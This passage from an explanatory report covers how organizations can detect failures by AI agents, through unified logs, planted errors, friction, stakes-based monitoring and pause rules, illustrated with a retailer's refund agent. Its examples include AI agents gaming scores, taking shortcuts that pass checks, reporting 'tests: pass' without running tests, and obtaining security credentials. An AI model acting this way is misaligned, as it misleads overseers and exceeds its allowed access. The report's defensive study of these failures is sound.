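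These logs also record staff. The warehouse scans show how fast each worker is, and the approvals show which reviewer clicks without reading. That could help a company find an overloaded reviewer, but it could also frighten people. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. Clerks who expect managers to use the log against them may discuss problems outside the logged systems or stop raising them. The retailer could limit who may look up individuals and replace names with codes that an investigator could reverse only for a good reason.

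Finally, a central log is an attractive target because it may contain customers' messages, bank details and any passwords that agents used in their tool calls. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents used the security-tool credentials they obtained in July to hide anything, but a log is much safer in a store that agents can't change or delete. A central log can also stop recording without anyone noticing, as the audit logs of some OpenAI customers did, so it needs an alarm that goes off when the number of entries falls unexpectedly.

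### Whether logging shortens time to detection

No published study appears to show that unified logging of agents' actions helps organizations find failures sooner. The broader evidence on AI security is also thin. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said there are no large, long-term studies yet comparing incident rates under different kinds of security framework because the field is too new, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*.

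The indirect support is weak. Hugging Face's quick analysis of its records came after it had detected the intrusion. In ACFE's collection, automated monitoring caught frauds sooner than tips did, but those frauds may have been easier to see.

Comparing detection times before and after a company introduces unified logging could wrongly suggest that the company has become worse at noticing failures. Suppose it used to find two failures a year, each after ten days. With the new log, it finds two similar failures after ten days each and a third that has been running for 400 days. Its average time to detection has risen from ten days to 140, even though it is noticing more failures.

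The retailer could run a simple test on last year's bad refunds that customers and auditors exposed, by running the query on the records as they stood each day to see when it would have flagged each one. If people found them after 90 days on average and the query would have flagged them after 14, the log could have cut detection time by up to 76 days. But this test leaves out the bad refunds that nobody found, and it assumes that someone would have read the results immediately. The retailer could get better evidence by connecting its warehouses to the log in a random order, planting the same false refunds at connected and unconnected ones, and timing how long staff take to notice them.

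## Practices that keep people able to notice

Even with a unified log, people have to complete the rest of the detection chain. Organizations have practices for each step, but many come from airports and cockpits, and few researchers have tested them on people who supervise AI agents. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public information, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field.

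### Auditing the original records

An auditor can repair the "seen" step by picking some tasks at random and opening the customer's message, the payment and the warehouse scan herself, instead of relying on an agent's summaries.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give an example of why checking an agent's result isn't enough. Biologists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The biologists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

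Reading through an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question, a total of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read. When auditing a refund for a television, an auditor can save time by first checking whether the returned television is on the warehouse shelf, and opening the agent's log only if it isn't.

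AI can do some of this checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in AI drafts based on company financial statements and had an AI reviewer look for them. With one lookup in the original statements, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. A company buying an AI reviewer should therefore ask how many original records it opens. Nine lookups might cover very little of a real accounts department's records.

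Agents' full reports are also worth reading. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents exploited loopholes in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents had mentioned the loophole in their reports before the operator found it in the scores. Four incidents is a small sample, and reading reports doesn't help when they are false.

### Planting failures

Airports routinely plant fake threats for their staff to find. As a security officer looks at X-ray images of luggage, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of them. She presses a button if she suspects something, and the software immediately tells her whether the threat was fake. Airports use this technique, called threat image projection, to measure how well she recognizes threats. They also hope it helps her recognize more of them by offsetting the low-prevalence effect, which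 is people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked security officers' scores on projected threat images against covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security. The scores came from almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport. Officers found 79% of the real items, and an officer whose score on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item.

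The scores therefore provide some information about how well officers detect real threats, but they require a lot of data. About 100 images per officer gave a rough score, and the airport would have needed more than 200 for a score reliable enough to decide who needs retraining. Officers also became harder to tell apart as they improved, because most scores bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the images that almost everyone catches. They didn't test whether seeing fake threats makes officers better at finding real ones.

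An organization can also collect these scores and barely use them. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that airports' results from projected images were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hadn't analysed them nationally. The TSA also discovered that pass rates in one of its covert testing programmes were probably too high, and it didn't track whether airports carried out the recommendations from these tests.

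Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands shows that planting errors can measure how well people supervise an agent. No one has yet tested whether doing so regularly would keep reviewers alert.

Tests of AI reviewers suggest some ways to plant errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers, put only a few in each copy, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms. Without clean copies, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) created some of its 100 errors by deleting information, such as how a key measure was calculated. A retailer should also test for omissions, because a real failure, such as a television that never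 arrived, can appear as missing information. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a reason to buy a monitor from a different developer than the agent's.

Staff may resent planted errors or warn each other about them. According to *Covert Testing*, a TSA web page, the agency's covert tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology rather than to catch an officer making a mistake. A deployer that punishes people for every missed error will find it hard to claim the same purpose for its own tests.

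Monitors need testing as well. OpenAI added new safeguards and reran a small set of tasks on which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This test, like OpenAI's test on the Hugging Face breach, used failures the company already knew about.

### Working by hand

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. Both practices are meant to restore supervisors' ability to recognize failures.

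The best experimental support comes from a 1996 flight simulator study by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, in which people watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks. After 40 minutes, they were catching few of the automation's failures. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they caught significantly more failures than before.

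Ten minutes is too short to show much about skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to maintain pilots' skills by having them fly by hand more often when conditions allow. It is unknown how much practice an AI agent's supervisor would need.

If a retailer has staff process 5% of refunds by hand, it gives up roughly 5% of the time the agent saves. It can offset some of that loss by having staff decide each refund before they see the agent's answer, because each disagreement is then a possible mistake to investigate. Rotating people through the warehouse would also restore some of the news that clerks used to pass between departments.

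### Deliberate friction and what it costs

Deciding before seeing the agent's answer is one form of deliberate friction, which makes people think before they can continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe other forms, in which a reviewer might choose whether to see the agent's output, answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or verify a fact before the agent takes a consequential step.

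The evidence on how to keep people from relying too much on AI is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. In one-off decisions, friction reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. But three kinds of friction failed with 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. These experiments tested advice, which is easier to check than an agent's long series of actions.

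One objection to friction is that it cancels the savings for which the company bought the agent. Mitchell and colleagues answer other objections, including that people will adapt and that better tools will solve the problem, but not this one. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if someone has to review every action. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works aren't independent support for friction. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight people who used agents were unhappy with checking only at the end, but one would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

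If a clerk takes six minutes to process a refund and five to check one that the agent processed, checking every refund saves only one minute on each, which may not cover the cost of the agent. Checking one in ten saves an average of five and a half minutes per refund. The objection that checking uses up the time saved therefore holds against checking every action, but it is much weaker against checking a few, provided that the company chooses the right ones.

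Mitchell and colleagues also propose that deployers watch for reviewers who spend less and less time on each decision while approving as many as before. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game it. A reviewer who knows her manager is timing her can leave a file open without reading it.

### Monitoring according to the stakes

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes a way to choose which actions to monitor most closely. The report had co-authors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. It uses "real-time failure detection" to mean software that follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. This makes failures visible and can shorten the time before someone acts.

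How much detection an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what its design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more than one that follows a fixed procedure. Here is how a retailer might apply the proposal:

| Agent's action | Stakes | Reversible? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply for a clerk to send | Low | Yes | Read a sample each week |
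| Pays a $40 refund | Low | Hardly | Software checks the order before payment |
| Pays a $600 refund | Medium | Hardly | Wait for the warehouse's scan |
| Deletes customers' records | High | No | A person approves |

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agents themselves, and that badly tuned monitors can overwhelm people or miss critical failures. OpenAI puts the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20% (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). But Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the compute overhead of a filter on its models' answers from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic now runs a check that uses little compute on everything, and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags.

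Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring agents against people who would rather restrict what agents can do. They argue that restrictions only address failures a company can predict, and that monitoring is for the rest. But sorting actions by stakes also requires prediction. Partnership on AI lists summarizing content as a low-stakes task, but the stakes aren't low if the board relies on a summary in which an agent wrote "tests: pass" without running any tests.

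### Getting the news to someone who can act

An employee who recognizes a failure may still keep quiet about it, which can prevent its repair. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report anything unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove the names and alert whoever can fix the hazard. The FAA generally won't penalize someone for an accidental violation they reported within ten days.

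NASA can't fine anyone or take away a pilot's licence, so people can more easily trust it with reports of their own mistakes. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is.

A retailer with six people in its refund department can't copy this directly, because the details of a report would reveal who wrote it. A trade association could instead collect reports from many retailers, and might also notice that several had bought the same faulty agent. The approach comes from aviation and is untested with AI agents. Passi and Singh add that organizations should report cases like the fruit flies, where an agent's answer was fine but its method was wrong.

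Customers and outside researchers also need a way to report failures. Customers should be able to reach a person instead of the agent, and one employee should see all their complaints together. For security flaws, many companies already publish a contact address and promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies give similar protection to people who test their models in good faith. Someone should also be responsible for answering messages to the contact address by a deadline, so that a warning doesn't sit in the inbox as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did.

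### Who can stop an agent

The last step is acting on the warning. A company can name one owner for the refund agent, or for each day's batch of refunds, instead of having a clerk sign for every payment. Passi and Singh recommend deciding in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access, make it redo work and inspect its records, and giving those people enough time to do it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit from approving its work. If the head of customer support earns a bonus for fast refunds, someone else should also be able to stop the agent.

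A new OpenAI rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that one of the most severe alerts is false; otherwise, they must pause the activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring is designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection. OpenAI is also clarifying who can approve restarting a run, and it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

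The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping its tests more than five and a half hours after a security alert. If that alert had counted as most severe, the rule's deadline would have been about five hours earlier. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because staff who expected hacking could have called that day's alert a false alarm.

Pausing makes sense when the chance that an alert is real, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent, exceeds the harm the pause would cause. A false alarm at OpenAI could leave a lot of expensive computing power idle. If a retailer's agent pays 1,000 refunds a week around the clock, a half-hour pause delays about three of them, so the retailer can reasonably pause on much weaker evidence than OpenAI can.

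### A plan for the refund agent

Suppose a mid-sized retailer's agent pays those 1,000 refunds a week, averaging $60 each. It holds refunds of $200 or more until the warehouse scans the parcel, so they aren't part of this count. Staff used to spend six minutes on each refund, or 100 hours a week. The retailer keeps four of them part-time to carry out this plan, in which all the figures are invented:

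| What staff do each week | Step repaired | Hours | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate about 30 refunds with no warehouse scan after 14 days | Seen | 2.5 | No, ordinary bookkeeping |
| Audit the original records of 20 random refunds from a month ago | Seen | 5 | Partly, with AI reviewers |
| Plant two false refunds among these 50 files | Recognized | 1 | As a measurement, but not as a way to keep people alert |
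| Decide 40 refunds by hand before seeing the agent's answer | Recognized | 4 | No, from flight simulators and experiments on AI advice |
| Read every complaint and confidential report | Passed on | 2 | No, from aviation |
| Review the results with the agent's owner | Acted on | 0.5 | In use at OpenAI and elsewhere, but with little evidence of its effect |

Each week, the audits check 20 refunds from a month earlier so that the parcels have had time to arrive. Within three weeks, they would probably find a problem that affects 5% of refunds.

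Planting false refunds tests whether the team notices errors. One might have no returned parcel, and another might have a scan for the wrong product. Someone outside the team keeps a secret list of them so that no real customer suffers and the accounts stay correct. Once a month, an employee also buys something, claims to have returned it and sends nothing back, which tests the whole chain, including the search for missing scans.

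The retailer records what share of planted refunds the team catches, how long that takes, and whether staff, software or customers find each real failure first. It should start planting refunds three months before it deploys the agent, to establish a baseline. If staff catch 21 of 26 planted refunds in that time, their true catch rate is probably between 62% and 91%, so only a large decline would show up quickly. The retailer should score the team rather than individuals, because with two planted refunds a week shared among four people, it would take almost four years to collect 100 results for each person.

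Anyone may pause the agent, but only its owner may restart it. If the agent sends a refund to a card that doesn't match the order, staff must pause it unless they can explain why within 30 minutes. They also pause it if more than 46 refunds in a week lack a parcel scan. The normal number is 30, so chance alone should push it above 46 less than once in several years, though a postal strike that delays parcels could also do so. If the team misses three planted refunds in a row, its members do more refunds by hand for a month.

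The plan takes 15 of the 100 hours that the agent saves, whereas checking every refund for five minutes would take 83. At $40 an hour, the plan costs $600 a week. If 1% of refunds are bad, the retailer would recover only $600 even if it got the money back from all ten. The plan is worthwhile mainly as insurance against a larger failure that nobody has predicted. A retailer that can't afford all of it could start with the missing scans and the planted refunds, which together take three and a half hours.
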